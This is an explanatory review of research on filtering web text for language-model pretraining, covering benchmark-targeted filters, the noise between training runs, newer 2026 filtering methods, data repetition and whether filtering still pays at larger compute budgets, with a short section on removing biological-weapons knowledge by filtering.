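Leaked test questions don't explain BETR's gains. In a shorter run, targeting the benchmarks' practice questions gave a score of 62.3, compared with 62.4 for targeting the real test questions. Removing overlaps with the tests lowered the score by only 0.2 points, and even the top-ranked pages were only moderately similar to the questions.

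### Is a good filter just a way of teaching to the test?

Nait Saada and colleagues, whose paper first appeared as *The Data-Quality Illusion*, see filtering only as a way to make the training text more like the tests, which suggests that the rankings depend heavily on the tests. They also compared filtering with importance sampling, which draws web pages in proportions that match a chosen set of examples as closely as possible.

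When the examples of good text came from OpenOrca, importance sampling produced a model that predicted OpenOrca well but did worse on ARC-Easy than a model trained on classifier-filtered text. Classifier filtering did better because the examples it favours, those least like ordinary web text, happened to be closer to the benchmarks. When the examples were ARC-Easy's own questions, matching them closely raised the ARC-Easy score. Further training on the top tenth of another set, KnowledgePile, also improved a model's ARC-Easy score, while training on the whole set did not.

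A document's style can also affect whether it passes a quality classifier. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) reports that rewriting a document in the style of Wikipedia can move it past the classifier's cut-off, even though the rewriting adds no knowledge.

Defenders of filtering can reasonably reply that benchmarks were designed to test abilities people want from a model, such as knowing science or understanding everyday situations, so text that helps with them should be useful elsewhere too. BETR's results partly support this. The version aimed at the 39 tests did as well as DCLM's classifier on the ten tests it had not targeted. BETR's score on those ten stayed flat as the researchers went from one target benchmark to five, then rose steadily as they added more. This suggests that the problem is a narrow set of tests, and that a broad set is a reasonable guide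 to which text is useful.

Nait Saada and colleagues themselves recommend filtering as a way to remove bad text. Spam and broken pages are of little use for any purpose, so the gain from removing them shouldn't depend much on which benchmarks a developer uses. The choice among the remaining pages probably does depend on the benchmarks. DCLM's filter removes 90% of a corpus that heuristic rules have already cleaned, and it's hard to believe that everything it removes is junk.

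A fair comparison would finalize the filters first, then score them on tests that nobody had used to develop them. The comparisons above come close, but DCLM's classifier and both versions of BETR were each developed with some of these tests as a guide.

### What the scores leave out

CORE is a poor measure of mathematical ability. Instruction tuning raised the final DCLM model's GSM8K score from 2.1% to 52.5%, but slightly lowered its scores on DCLM's two main measures, from 56.0 to 55.0 on CORE and from 63.9 to 62.9 on MMLU. The average over all 53 tasks did rise, from 43.7 to 46.5, and GSM8K alone accounts for about one point of that increase.

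Scores on the benchmark also depend little on a model's ability to read long documents. Li and colleagues trained the model on about 100 billion more tokens to raise its input limit from 2,048 tokens to 8,192. CORE rose by 1.1 points, and the model correctly answered 46.1% of questions about a set of 20 documents, which had previously been too long for its input.

Li and colleagues tested the final model for bias and toxic output separately from the 53 tasks:

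| Test | DCLM | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B v0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recognizing toxic comments (higher is better) | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Share of toxic continuations (lower is better) | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| BBQ, questions designed to reveal bias (higher is better) | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| WinoGender, gender stereotypes (higher is better) | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.48 |

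The DCLM model wrote toxic text about as rarely as its peers but was the worst at recognizing it. It scored 21 points below Llama 3 on recognition, although their CORE scores were similar, at 57.1 and 57.6. A developer who needed a model to help moderate comments couldn't learn of this gap from CORE. Li and colleagues don't explain it. A model may need to read a good deal of abuse to learn to recognize it, in which case deleting toxic sentences, as Dolma's filter does, could also make a model worse at this task.

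All of the DCLM training text is English, and Li and colleagues leave other languages to future work. *Gaperon* compares OLMo 2 7B, whose web text came from DCLM-Baseline, with the team's own French and English 8B model. With five worked examples, OLMo 2 averaged 77.7 on the English tests against 68.0 for the bilingual model. On the French tests, it averaged 55.5 against 65.3. The ranking reversed with the language of the tests, though the models differ in more than their data.

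*Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) covers part of what DCLM left out by comparing quality classifiers across languages. It trains a one-billion-parameter model on the part of FineWeb2 that each classifier selects. Each classifier's final score is its average rank across the benchmarks, so a very large gain on one test can't make up for poor results on the others.

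### Removing knowledge without moving the benchmarks

Filtering can also change what a model knows without changing its general scores. O'Brien and colleagues did this deliberately, to release models that anyone could download but that lacked knowledge relevant to biological weapons. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each. Most of this was a deduplicated version of DCLM's data, and the last 50 billion tokens were richer in instructions and specialist text.

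The filter first checked each document against a list of technical terms. About 8.4% of the pretraining documents contained two or more of these terms. The stricter version deleted all of these documents. Another version sent the flagged documents from the last training stage to a small classifier, which returned the harmless ones to the training set. This second step took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

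The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests, including HellaSwag, PIQA and the 53 MMLU subjects unrelated to the filter. But with whole-answer scoring, the filtered models did no better than chance on the weapons-related biology questions. A developer comparing these corpora only on the usual benchmarks would have concluded that they were equivalent.

The scoring method also matters. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, which tunes a model after pretraining to disrupt its internal processing of harmful material. Circuit breaking looked better with multiple-choice scoring, while filtering looked slightly better with whole-answer scoring. The researchers suspect that general test-taking strategies can help models when the options are shown. If so, whole-answer scores are a better measure of a model's knowledge.

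Filtering was much harder to undo than existing methods applied after pretraining. The filtered models still lacked most of the knowledge after 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times what those methods had withstood. However, a filtered model can use the missing information if someone puts it into the prompt. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) also questions whether the resistance to further training comes only from the information that the filter removed.

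The general benchmarks would also have missed some of the damage such a filter might do. O'Brien and colleagues tested high-school and college biology but left virology and medical genetics out of their MMLU scores, because these subjects overlap too much with the weapons-related questions. They also chose to remove too much rather than too little when filtering. A virology student might well find the filtered model less useful, and the reported general scores wouldn't show it.

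One way to reduce this loss is to remove less text at a time. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) filters individual tokens, because deleting a whole document to remove an unwanted passage often throws away good text too.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), filtering seems more effective against broad areas of knowledge than against narrower behaviours. A list of terms can find the documents where knowledge of virology is concentrated, because they use its vocabulary, but it wouldn't pick out the source of a habit such as flattering the user, which could come from almost any kind of text.

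## Have later filtering methods done better?

Four papers published in 2026 compare new filtering methods with DCLM-Baseline, FineWeb-Edu or the classifiers behind them, and all four report gains. Most gains are between one and four points, on averages chosen separately for each paper. Three of the four papers report only one training run per dataset, so whether the new methods are better depends partly on how far two scores can differ by chance.

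### How much do identical runs differ?

A number called the seed determines the network's random initial weights and the order of the training documents. Models that differ only in their seed have similar abilities, but they disagree on questions where two options look almost equally likely. OpenBookQA has 500 questions, so ten extra wrong answers lower a model's score by two points. Scores also rise and fall between checkpoints. *Signal and Noise* treats the seed, the data order and the choice of checkpoint as separate sources of noise, and notes that measuring seed noise takes too much compute for large models.

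*The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, which introduces one of the four filters, has the most useful measurements. For each dataset in its main comparison, it reports the standard deviation of scores across three models trained with different seeds. The standard deviation of the average score on 11 tests ranged from 0.02 to 0.64 points. The pooled value is about 0.39 points for models with 1.34 billion parameters and 0.20 points for models with 3.33 billion.

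If σ is the standard deviation between runs and each dataset gets n runs, chance alone produces a gap larger than

1.96 × σ × √(2/n)

only about one time in 20. With one run per dataset, this comes to about 1.1 points for the smaller models and 0.6 for the larger ones. With three runs it falls to about 0.6 and 0.3.

CORE seems to be noisier. Li, Gardner and colleagues found standard deviations of 0.7 and 1.0 at 1B-1x, which implies that two single runs must differ by two to three points for the difference to be convincing. Part of this noise comes from CORE's correction for guessing, which magnifies small differences in accuracy. The DCLM team says it could not study run-to-run variation sufficiently.

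Some published figures understate how much training runs vary. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports averages of 55.7, 55.5 and 55.6 for three runs of a 1.6-billion-parameter model on DCLM text. But the runs shared the first 90% of their training and differed only in the text of the last 10%, and their CommonsenseQA scores still differed by up to 1.7 points.

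*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tests whether training a model on artificial sequences before real text helps, and repeats its runs with three seeds. The baseline averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5, and the method added 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7. The effect on a grammar test varied much more, from −0.3 to +0.9.

*PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) compared training runs from ten random seeds at each of five model sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. Most runs developed in much the same way, but some went unusually well or badly. A developer who trains only one model can't tell whether it is one of these outliers.

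### Getting a language model's opinion of billions of pages

To build FineWeb-Edu, Hugging Face had a large language model grade 460,000 pages, then trained a small classifier to predict the grades. TBDFiltering and Edu-QuRating also start from a large model's judgments, but they use different methods to collect them and extend them to other pages.

*TBDFILTERING* (Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues, 2026) replaces the small classifier with grades from a large language model. It converts each page into an embedding, groups similar pages into clusters, and merges the clusters into a six-level tree. Starting at the top, it samples up to 100 passages from a cluster, uses Gemini 2.5 Flash to grade each from 0 to 5, and rescales the average to between 0 and 1. One version keeps the whole cluster if the average is at least 0.6, discards it if the average is 0.2 or less, and otherwise moves down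 to the smaller clusters inside it. For example, a cluster of medical pages that averages 0.4 might split into patient guides, which it keeps, and clinic adverts, which it discards.

The paper proves that, with probability 1 − δ, the average quality of the pages kept is at least

t − √(log(1.3K/δ) / N)

where t is the threshold for keeping a cluster, K is the number of clusters in the final division and N is the number of passages graded per cluster. This guarantee is weak at the settings the team used. With 100 grades per cluster, 1,000 final clusters and 95% confidence, the square root is 0.32, so a threshold of 0.6 guarantees an average of only 0.28. In practice the team used a less cautious statistical interval.

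The method may also need far more grading than FineWeb-Edu did. Busa-Fekete and colleagues report that the model graded fewer than 10% of the passages, but their copy of FineWeb has 5.85 billion documents, so that could still mean up to nearly 600 million grades, more than a thousand times as many as Hugging Face collected.

They trained Gemma 3 models of three sizes on 172 billion tokens each, taken from The Pile, C4 or FineWeb. They tried the tree filter with FineWeb-Edu's grading instructions and with more general ones, and also ran FineWeb-Edu's own classifier on the same corpora. Averaging the paper's scores on eight tests gives these results for FineWeb:

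| Filter | 270 million parameters | 1 billion | 4 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 39.4 | 44.2 | 48.8 |
| FineWeb-Edu classifier | 39.2 | 45.3 | 50.2 |
| Tree filter, FineWeb-Edu instructions | 41.0 | 46.6 | 50.8 |
| Tree filter, general instructions | 41.2 | 46.9 | 50.8 |

Both versions of the tree filter beat unfiltered text in all nine combinations of corpus and model size. No runs were repeated, but winning against nine separate baselines partly makes up for that, so the filter is almost certainly better than no filter. With the same instructions, it also beat the FineWeb-Edu classifier in eight of the nine combinations, by 1.1 points on average. However, Busa-Fekete and colleagues call this comparison inconclusive because different language models supplied the grades, Gemini 2.5 Flash for the tree and Llama-3-70B-Instruct for the classifier. The lead could come from the tree,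 better grades, or both.

The size of the gain is also uncertain because the paper reports improvements as percentages of the baseline's score, which exaggerates progress on tests where the models are guessing. The largest model trained on unfiltered FineWeb scored 22.2 on OpenBookQA, where random guessing scores 25. The general tree filter raised this to 25.9, which counts as a 17% improvement although neither model did meaningfully better than chance.

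The other problem is the result on C4. The filter takes the highest-scoring documents until it has 172 billion tokens, which is 4% of FineWeb and about half of The Pile. C4 has only 173 billion tokens, so this rule would keep nearly all of it, yet both versions beat unfiltered C4 at every size. Perhaps the filter cut more than the rule implies and the models saw the remaining text more than once.

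Garrod, Ince and colleagues (2026), in *Edu-QuRating*, ask for comparisons instead of grades. GPT-4.1-mini reads two excerpts and judges which is better on one criterion, such as factual accuracy. From these judgments the team trained a Gemma model with four billion parameters to give each text a score s, so that the probability of text j beating text i is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_j − s_i)))

A text that scores 1.5 should be chosen over one that scores 0.5 about 73% of the time. After training, the model scores each text separately, which avoids comparing hundreds of millions of pages in pairs. Its scores agreed with GPT-4.1-mini's choices on 91.7% of new pairs.

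Garrod and colleagues scored 322 million pages of FineWeb-Edu-Fortified, a more thoroughly deduplicated version of FineWeb-Edu. They kept the 16.1% of pages that scored above the median on all three of factual accuracy, engagement and teaching structure. Three unrelated criteria would have kept 12.5%, so these criteria overlap only a little.

They then trained one-billion-parameter models on 45 billion tokens each, changing only the 70% of the mixture that came from the web. The FineWeb-Edu baseline averaged 38.1% on nine tests, and the filtered text averaged 39.0%. A run that accidentally used a stricter threshold for teaching structure and looser ones for the other two criteria did better, at 39.6%. A half-and-half mixture of that text with DCLM data also did better.

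The intended filter's gain of 1.0 point is about what chance can produce between two single runs of this size. The other two gains, of nearly 1.6 points, are harder to attribute to chance, but all three comparisons use the same baseline run, so a baseline that scored low by chance would inflate them all. The paper's error bars cover only the choice of test questions, not variation between training runs. Some of the gain may also come from the extra deduplication rather than the scores.

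Garrod and colleagues say they ran each configuration only once because of limited resources. But scoring the pages took about 2,300 GPU hours, and each training run took about 384. Running the baseline and the intended filter three times each would have required four more runs, or about 1,500 GPU hours.

### Choosing pages by the words in the tests

The filter in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* uses only word counts. It measures unigram cross-entropy (UCE), which compares how often each word w appears in a set of tests, Q(w), with how often it appears in the corpus, P(w):

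UCE = −Σ Q(w) log₂ P(w)

Suppose a test contained only the words "plant" and "water", equally often. If one word in 1,024 of the corpus is "plant" and one in 256 is "water", UCE is (10 + 8)/2 = 9 bits. If both words were four times as rare, it would be 11 bits. A lower UCE means the corpus uses the test's vocabulary more. For every document, the filter calculates how much UCE would change if that document were removed, then discards the 80% of documents that raise UCE most.

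The paper aimed the filter at seven tests, including ARC, HellaSwag and PIQA, and kept four others out of the selection. It trained each model on 70 billion tokens. These are the gains over a random sample of the same corpus, averaged over three seeds:

| Corpus | Parameters | Seven targeted tests | Four other tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DCLM | 1.34 billion | +3.64 | −0.35 |
| DCLM | 3.33 billion | +3.31 | +0.81 |
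| FineWeb-Edu | 1.34 billion | +2.73 | +0.80 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 3.33 billion | +1.84 | +0.76 |

The gains on the targeted tests are far larger than the variation between seeds, so this is the best-supported improvement of the four, but it is also the least general. When the filter targeted three of the other tests instead, the larger model trained on DCLM text gained 1.2 points on those three and fell 1.7 points below the random sample on the original seven. BETR, the embedding method that also targets chosen tests, lost three to five points on the four other tests under the same conditions. The paper describes its gains as an upper bound and does not propose the filter for general use.

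Word counts also don't capture abilities that depend on word order. DCLM text matched the vocabulary of BLiMP, a grammar test, better than C4 text did. But in a separate set of experiments, the model trained on DCLM scored 61.0 on BLiMP and the one trained on C4 scored 80.5.

The paper also tested the filter on a 30-billion-parameter model that had finished its first stage of pretraining and scored 71.2 on MMLU. Continuing on about two trillion tokens of the usual mixture raised the score to 75.6. Continuing on 200 billion tokens, with a web portion that contained only pages that passed the filter, raised it to 74.3. That looks very efficient, but without a run on 200 billion tokens of the unfiltered mixture, it's impossible to tell how much the filter contributed.

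### Balancing quality against variety

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *CuraWeb* that relying on one quality score makes a corpus too narrow. By their count, the three largest topics make up 48.2% of FineWeb-Edu, compared with 26.5% of CuraWeb, the two-trillion-token corpus they built at the Chinese company Meituan.

Before any filtering, a 300-million-parameter model trained on GPT-4o's labels sorted every page by topic and scored it on nine qualities. The team then loosened the usual heuristic filters, because some of them, such as limits on symbols, also remove pages with formulas. Pages that the model had labelled as mathematics, science or code skipped these filters altogether. The looser filters kept 34.2 billion of 39.1 billion documents, while the traditional ones would have kept 12.7 billion. Of the remaining pages, the team dropped those that scored too low on writing, coherence,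 completeness or safety.

MinHash removed near copies, and a comparison of embeddings then found pages that repeat a template, such as salary calculators for different states. The team gave each page points for its matches, from two for a similarity just above 0.90 to eight for one above 0.99, and removed it only if the total exceeded ten. One match was never enough, because technical pages can be very similar just by sharing vocabulary. Among the closest matches, this scoring cut the share of wrongly identified duplicates from 37.5% to 28.0%.

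The last step draws documents at random, with better chances for those that score well on a weighted sum:

score = 0.6 × content value + 0.4 × diversity

Diversity is higher for pages unlike others in the corpus. The program then raises the score to a power, which widens the differences. If the power were three, a page scoring 0.8 would get eight times the weight of one scoring 0.4. A further term makes low-scoring pages even less likely to be chosen.

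After 200 billion training tokens, the CuraWeb model averaged 48.1 on ten tests. DCLM-Baseline scored 46.3, Nvidia's Nemotron-CC 45.7, Dolma 3 45.3 and FineWeb-Edu 44.3. CuraWeb's lead over DCLM-Baseline was 1.8 points, and 1.95 after a trillion tokens. A gap this large would be unusual between two identical runs, so CuraWeb is probably better on this average.

However, three of the ten tests account for nearly 90% of the total lead of the model trained on CuraWeb. It led by 8.0 points on MMLU, 4.5 on GSM8K and 3.8 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. On the other seven tests, its average lead was only 0.3 points, and on WinoGrande it was 2.6 points behind. MMLU scores can jump when a model of this size learns to handle lettered answer options, so part of the lead may come from that skill.

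In the team's ablations, removing the embedding-based deduplication or the weighted sampling lowered scores, but removing the extra model-based quality filter hardly changed them.

### Which results can be set side by side?

| Method | Source of the text | Parameters | Training tokens | Compared with | Tests | Runs per dataset |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TBDFiltering | The Pile, C4 and FineWeb, separately | 270 million, 1 billion, 4 billion | 172 billion | No filter, FineWeb-Edu classifier | 8 | 1 |
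| UCE filter | DCLM and FineWeb-Edu, separately | 1.34 billion, 3.33 billion | 70 billion | Random sample, BETR, another word-matching method | 11 | 3 |
| CuraWeb | Common Crawl, 2013–2024 | 3 billion (stated) | 200 billion, and 1 trillion for two corpora | DCLM, FineWeb-Edu, Nemotron-CC, Dolma 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Edu-QuRating | FineWeb-Edu-Fortified | 1 billion | 45 billion | FineWeb-Edu | 9 | 1 |

Scores from different rows are not comparable, even for the same corpus and test. Models trained on DCLM text scored 71.6 on HellaSwag in the CuraWeb experiments and 48.5 in the UCE paper's comparison of corpora, which used a 3.36-billion-parameter model trained on 60 billion tokens. The 23-point gap between the two setups is several times the largest gain reported for any of the four methods.

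The CuraWeb model may also be larger than its stated 3 billion parameters, since the layer sizes in the paper's table of settings imply 7.5 to 8 billion. The same table lists a warm-up period, during which the learning rate rises, that is nearly five times as long as the whole 200-billion-token run. Someone trying to repeat the experiment would have to guess which entries are wrong.

Comparing gains is safer than comparing scores, but only if the tests match. At 3.33 billion parameters, the UCE filter raised the 11-test average by 2.4 points over a random sample of DCLM text, and CuraWeb beat DCLM-Baseline by 1.8 points on its ten tests, but the two sets of tests differ. The UCE paper left out MMLU because all of its models scored at chance level, and it had no mathematics test, so its average could not have captured most of CuraWeb's advantage. On the four tests that both papers used (HellaSwag,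 PIQA, SciQ and OpenBookQA), CuraWeb's average lead was 0.7 points. The UCE filter had selected its text to suit all four.

Comparisons between DCLM and FineWeb-Edu are more consistent across studies. DCLM led by 2.0 points in the CuraWeb experiments and by 1.3 and 1.5 points with the UCE paper's random samples. Both results match the DCLM team's ranking, although Hugging Face found the two datasets almost equal.

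### What was lost by leaving DCLM's rules

None of the four papers combined DCLM's competition scales, its pool and CORE. The UCE paper came closest. It copied the design of the 1B-1x model but trained it on 70 billion tokens instead of 28.8 billion, with a different tokenizer and learning rate, and reported its own averages. CuraWeb followed DCLM's text extraction method but used Common Crawl snapshots up to 2024, while DCLM-Pool stops before 2023.

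Most obviously, the four methods have no common score. If each team had trained at 1B-1x and reported CORE, readers could have compared the methods with each other and with fastText, perplexity filtering and the rest, without training anything themselves. A small team could do this, because a 1B-1x run takes about 240 H100 hours, less than one of Edu-QuRating's training runs.

Testing these methods on a shared pool would also have shown how much of their gains came from better selection rather than better source text. CuraWeb's lead over DCLM-Baseline may come partly from newer pages, and Edu-QuRating could select only from pages that FineWeb-Edu's classifier had already approved. TBDFiltering kept 4% of one corpus and half of another, so its gains combine the effects of the filter's quality and its strictness. DCLM's fixed pools give every participant the same opportunity to filter strictly.

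Following DCLM's rules would not have ruled out chance as the explanation for a filter's gain, since DCLM also relied mostly on single runs. Three runs each for a new filter and a baseline at 1B-1x would take about 1,440 H100 hours. If the standard deviation between runs is 0.7 to 1.0 CORE points, that would be enough to detect a gain of about 1.1 to 1.6 points.

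## Does filtering still pay with more compute?

Nearly all filter comparisons so far were made with plenty of text available. In DCLM, for instance, a participant could discard 98% of a pool and still train without repeating any text. Developers of the largest models can't discard that much. The stricter their filter, the sooner they run out of text and have to repeat pages or accept worse ones.

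### How soon does the filtered text run out?

At 20 tokens per parameter, DCLM-Baseline's 3.8 trillion tokens are enough to train a model of 190 billion parameters. Training that model takes about 4.3 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations (120N² for N parameters). The largest current training runs use about 5 × 10²⁶. At the same ratio of tokens to parameters, that much computation would train a model of two trillion parameters on 41 trillion tokens, or nearly 11 passes through DCLM-Baseline.

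Small models can run out of text too. Meta trained the 8B version of Llama 3.1 on 15 trillion tokens, about four times the size of DCLM-Baseline. *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024) estimates that removing all the near copies still in DCLM-Baseline would leave about 1.0 trillion tokens, enough for a model of only 50 billion parameters.

RefinedWeb's heuristic rules, without DCLM's quality classifier, leave roughly 38 trillion tokens, about ten times as much text as remains with the classifier. That is almost enough for a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations without repeating any text. The practical question is whether ten passes over the higher-quality text would train a better model than one pass over the larger, somewhat worse set.

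### What is a repeated token worth?

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained about 400 models on subsets of C4, some for a single pass and some for over a thousand. A few passes over the same data did almost no harm. An 8.7-billion-parameter model trained on 44 billion tokens four times ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained on 178 billion different tokens once. Scores on 19 language tasks also didn't drop noticeably until after about four passes.

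They summarized the results by converting repeated text into an equivalent amount of fresh text:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−(R − 1)/R*))

Here U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of passes, and R* is a constant that they estimated at about 15. Four passes over the same text are equivalent to training on 3.7U fresh tokens, ten passes to 7.8U, and 40 passes to 14.9U. The equivalent never exceeds 16U, however many times the text is repeated.

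The formula is too optimistic at the high end, because it doesn't allow a model to get worse with more training. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, compared repeated runs directly with runs on fresh text, using models of 23 to 361 million parameters. About a quarter of the repeated runs that they could check this way ended with a higher loss than a single pass over the same text. A second pass was still worth 87% to 102% of fresh text. The number of passes at which repeated tokens lose half their value, on average, was roughly

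R_c = 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

where D is the total number of training tokens and N the number of parameters. This gives five or six passes at 20 tokens per parameter and about ten at 300, with little effect from model size.

However, the best number of passes depends on model size when the corpus is fixed. On one billion tokens, it fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to four for one with two billion. A larger model has fewer unique tokens per parameter and starts memorizing sooner. When Chai and Xiong fixed the corpus at half a billion tokens, their fitted curves reached the lowest loss at 164 million parameters and 5.3 passes. Beyond that point, using more compute for either a bigger model or more passes raised the loss.

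The main argument against keeping the same filter as models grow is that it fixes the amount of unique text, which limits how low the loss can go.

### Should the filter get looser as training gets longer?

Strict filtering drew early doubts even when text was plentiful. Leo Gao found in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021) that aggressive filtering could lower a model's scores on a wide range of tasks. He suspected that a filter's score only roughly measures how useful text is, so that selecting very strictly for high scores eventually does harm.

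*Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (Goyal, Maini and colleagues, 2024) showed that the benefit of filtering can depend on training length. The experiment trained image-text models on a DataComp pool of 128 million captioned images, or on the 10% whose images and captions matched best. After 128 million training examples, counting repeats, the model trained on filtered data scored 7.5 points higher on average across 18 tasks. After about 450 million, when that model had seen each pair about 35 times, the model trained on the unfiltered pool scored higher.

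The best cut-off also loosened with longer training, from keeping 10% to 20% of the pairs in the shortest runs to keeping 40% in the longest. The exact crossing point probably doesn't carry over to text. These image models learn by comparing examples, so the number of possible comparisons grows with the square of the dataset's size. Goyal and colleagues note that the crossing might come much later with a larger pool.

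For language models, Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, found that the strict filter lasted much longer than one might expect. Several of them had worked on DCLM. They trained a 12.6-billion-parameter model on 252 billion tokens, the usual 20 per parameter, and reduced the number of unique DCLM-Baseline tokens so that the model saw them up to ten times:

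| Passes over the data | CORE, usual weight decay | CORE, best of three weight decays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 55.0 | 55.0 |
| 2 | 54.1 | 54.6 |
| 5 | 53.2 | 53.9 |
| 10 | 48.9 | 52.3 |

Ten passes over DCLM-Baseline still beat one pass over text filtered only by RefinedWeb's rules with the stronger weight decay, but not without it. Stronger weight decay makes memorizing harder, and Fang and colleagues suggest increasing it with roughly the square root of the number of passes.

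This compares ten passes over good text with one pass over ordinary text. A developer with even more compute would have to repeat both texts. Fang and colleagues expect that if text is much scarcer than compute, a few passes over the larger, ordinary set will probably beat very many over the smaller, good set, but they did not test this.

They also tried repeating documents selectively. From a 280-billion-token sample with as many near copies as DCLM-Baseline, they built several training sets of 138 billion tokens. An arbitrary half of the sample, copies included, gave a CORE score of 34.1. Using as many different documents as possible gave 40.4. Including up to five copies of the best documents and fewer of weaker ones gave 41.2. The difference between the last two scores is within the noise, but Ai2 did something similar for Dolma 3, where a document could appear up to seven times.

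### A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) concluded in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* that, with enough compute, it is best not to filter at all. The title alludes to an essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton, who argued that general methods that use more computation eventually outperform methods built on human judgment.

The main difference from DCLM's experiments is that Mohri and colleagues fixed a small pool of raw web text, rather than the number of training tokens, and trained for as long as it helped. They repeated each experiment, doubling the number of training steps each time, and tuned the weight decay. They tested each model five times during training and kept the best result. This gives the lowest loss that a model of a given size can reach with each dataset, however many passes it takes.

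The smallest pool had 670 million tokens from DCLM-Pool. Models of 15 million to seven billion parameters were trained on this pool and on five filtered versions of it, including one that used RefinedWeb's rules and one that used DCLM-Baseline's much stricter filter. Small models did better on filtered text, but models that were large enough and trained for long enough did better on the unfiltered pool than on any filtered version.

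The DCLM-Baseline filter keeps only about 2% of a pool. Here that left about 13 million tokens, fewer than the number of parameters in the smallest model. To check whether this was simply too little text, Mohri and colleagues repeated the comparison with 100 million DCLM-Baseline tokens, more than RefinedWeb's rules had left. The raw pool and the looser filters still did better when the model was large enough.

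They then varied the pool size and measured how much training the raw text needed to beat the best loss that any amount of training on RefinedWeb-filtered text could reach. For a model with one billion parameters, the results were roughly:

| Raw pool | Passes needed | Total tokens read |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 670 million tokens | 1 | 0.7 billion |
| 2 billion tokens | 3 | 6 billion |
| 10 billion tokens | 10 | 100 billion |

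With a pool 15 times larger, a model needs about 150 times as much training before raw text gives better results than filtered text, because more text remains after filtering and the model takes longer to exhaust it. Larger models reached this point in fewer passes, while an 80-million-parameter model never reached it with the largest pool.

### Why would bad text help?

Mohri and colleagues also deliberately made the pool worse by adding random text in some experiments and documents with shuffled words in others. Large models with enough training tolerated these additions. A 330-million-parameter model even reached a lower average loss when the pool contained twice as much shuffled text as ordinary text.

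Their explanation is that a large model can learn to tell kinds of text apart and handle each separately. The loss on the first token of a document supports this. The advantage of the shuffled text disappeared on that token, when a model can't yet know whether the words will be in order.

In a simple linear model, whether filtering helps depends on the rank r, which limits how many patterns the model can learn. Suppose the training data contains k tasks, each with one pattern to learn, and the inputs for different tasks never overlap. If r is at least k, the model can learn every task perfectly, and useless tasks do no harm. If r is smaller, the model can't learn every pattern, and useless tasks can take up capacity needed for useful ones. Filtering helps the smaller model by removing useless tasks.

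The argument explains why bad text might be harmless but not why it would help. With only two unique tokens per parameter, the 330-million-parameter model could easily memorize its training text, and almost anything that makes memorizing harder might have lowered the loss. In that case the shuffled documents helped as a regularizer, like weight decay, and not because they contained information. Mohri and colleagues raise this possibility but don't settle it.

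False statements are a different problem, since a model trained often enough on the claim that the capital of France is Copenhagen will presumably learn it. To see how common false statements are, they used keywords to find web pages related to MMLU questions in four subjects and had GPT5-mini classify the pages. For astronomy, an average of 2.03 pages per question supported the right answer and 0.14 contradicted it. In the other three subjects, supporting pages also outnumbered contradicting ones by at least 12 to one. This is reassuring, but subjects with distinctive keywords, such as world religions and medical genetics, may attract fewer errors than everyday health advice or politics.

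### How good is the estimate of 10³⁰ operations?

DCLM-Pool has 240 trillion tokens, so the experiments on small pools don't directly show when training on the whole pool would beat training on filtered text. Mohri and colleagues extrapolated in two ways, one assuming 600 training tokens per parameter, as for DeepSeek V4, and the other assuming four passes through the pool. In both, the whole pool overtakes filtered text near 10³⁰ operations. That is about 2,000 times the 5 × 10²⁶ they cite for current training runs and ten times the 10²⁹ they cite as a forecast for 2030. So even if the extrapolations are right, filtering should remain useful for some years.

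The two methods agree on the compute but imply models that differ tenfold in size, so their agreement is weaker than it looks. With the formula C = 6ND, 10³⁰ operations at 600 tokens per parameter gives a model of about 17 trillion parameters that reads the pool about 42 times. Four passes with the same compute give a model of about 170 trillion parameters. Forty-two passes is also far more than the 12 or 13 at which repeated text would have lost half its value, if the formula from Chai and Xiong held at that ratio. The estimate could still be right, because repetition would reduce the value of filtered text even more, but both sides of the comparison lie well outside what anyone has measured.

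The extrapolation is also very long. The largest pool in the experiments is 24,000 times smaller than DCLM-Pool. All the experiments together took a little over 20,000 hours on Nvidia H200 chips, or about 3 × 10²² operations at the speed of DCLM's 7B-1x run. The estimated crossing is at about 30 million times that much compute. A straight line that fits well over a few orders of magnitude could easily bend before that point.

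One reason filtering might still help with more compute is that the full archive contains proportionally more duplicates than a small sample. Fang and colleagues found that near copies made up 33% of DCLM-Baseline when they built it from the 7B-2x pool, and 83% when they used 20 times as many files. The raw pool probably has less distinct text than its 240 trillion tokens suggest, and a deduplicated, lightly filtered dataset might keep most of what is useful in it. Mohri and colleagues acknowledge this difference in duplication but don't expect it to change their general conclusion, especially since they repeat the data anyway.

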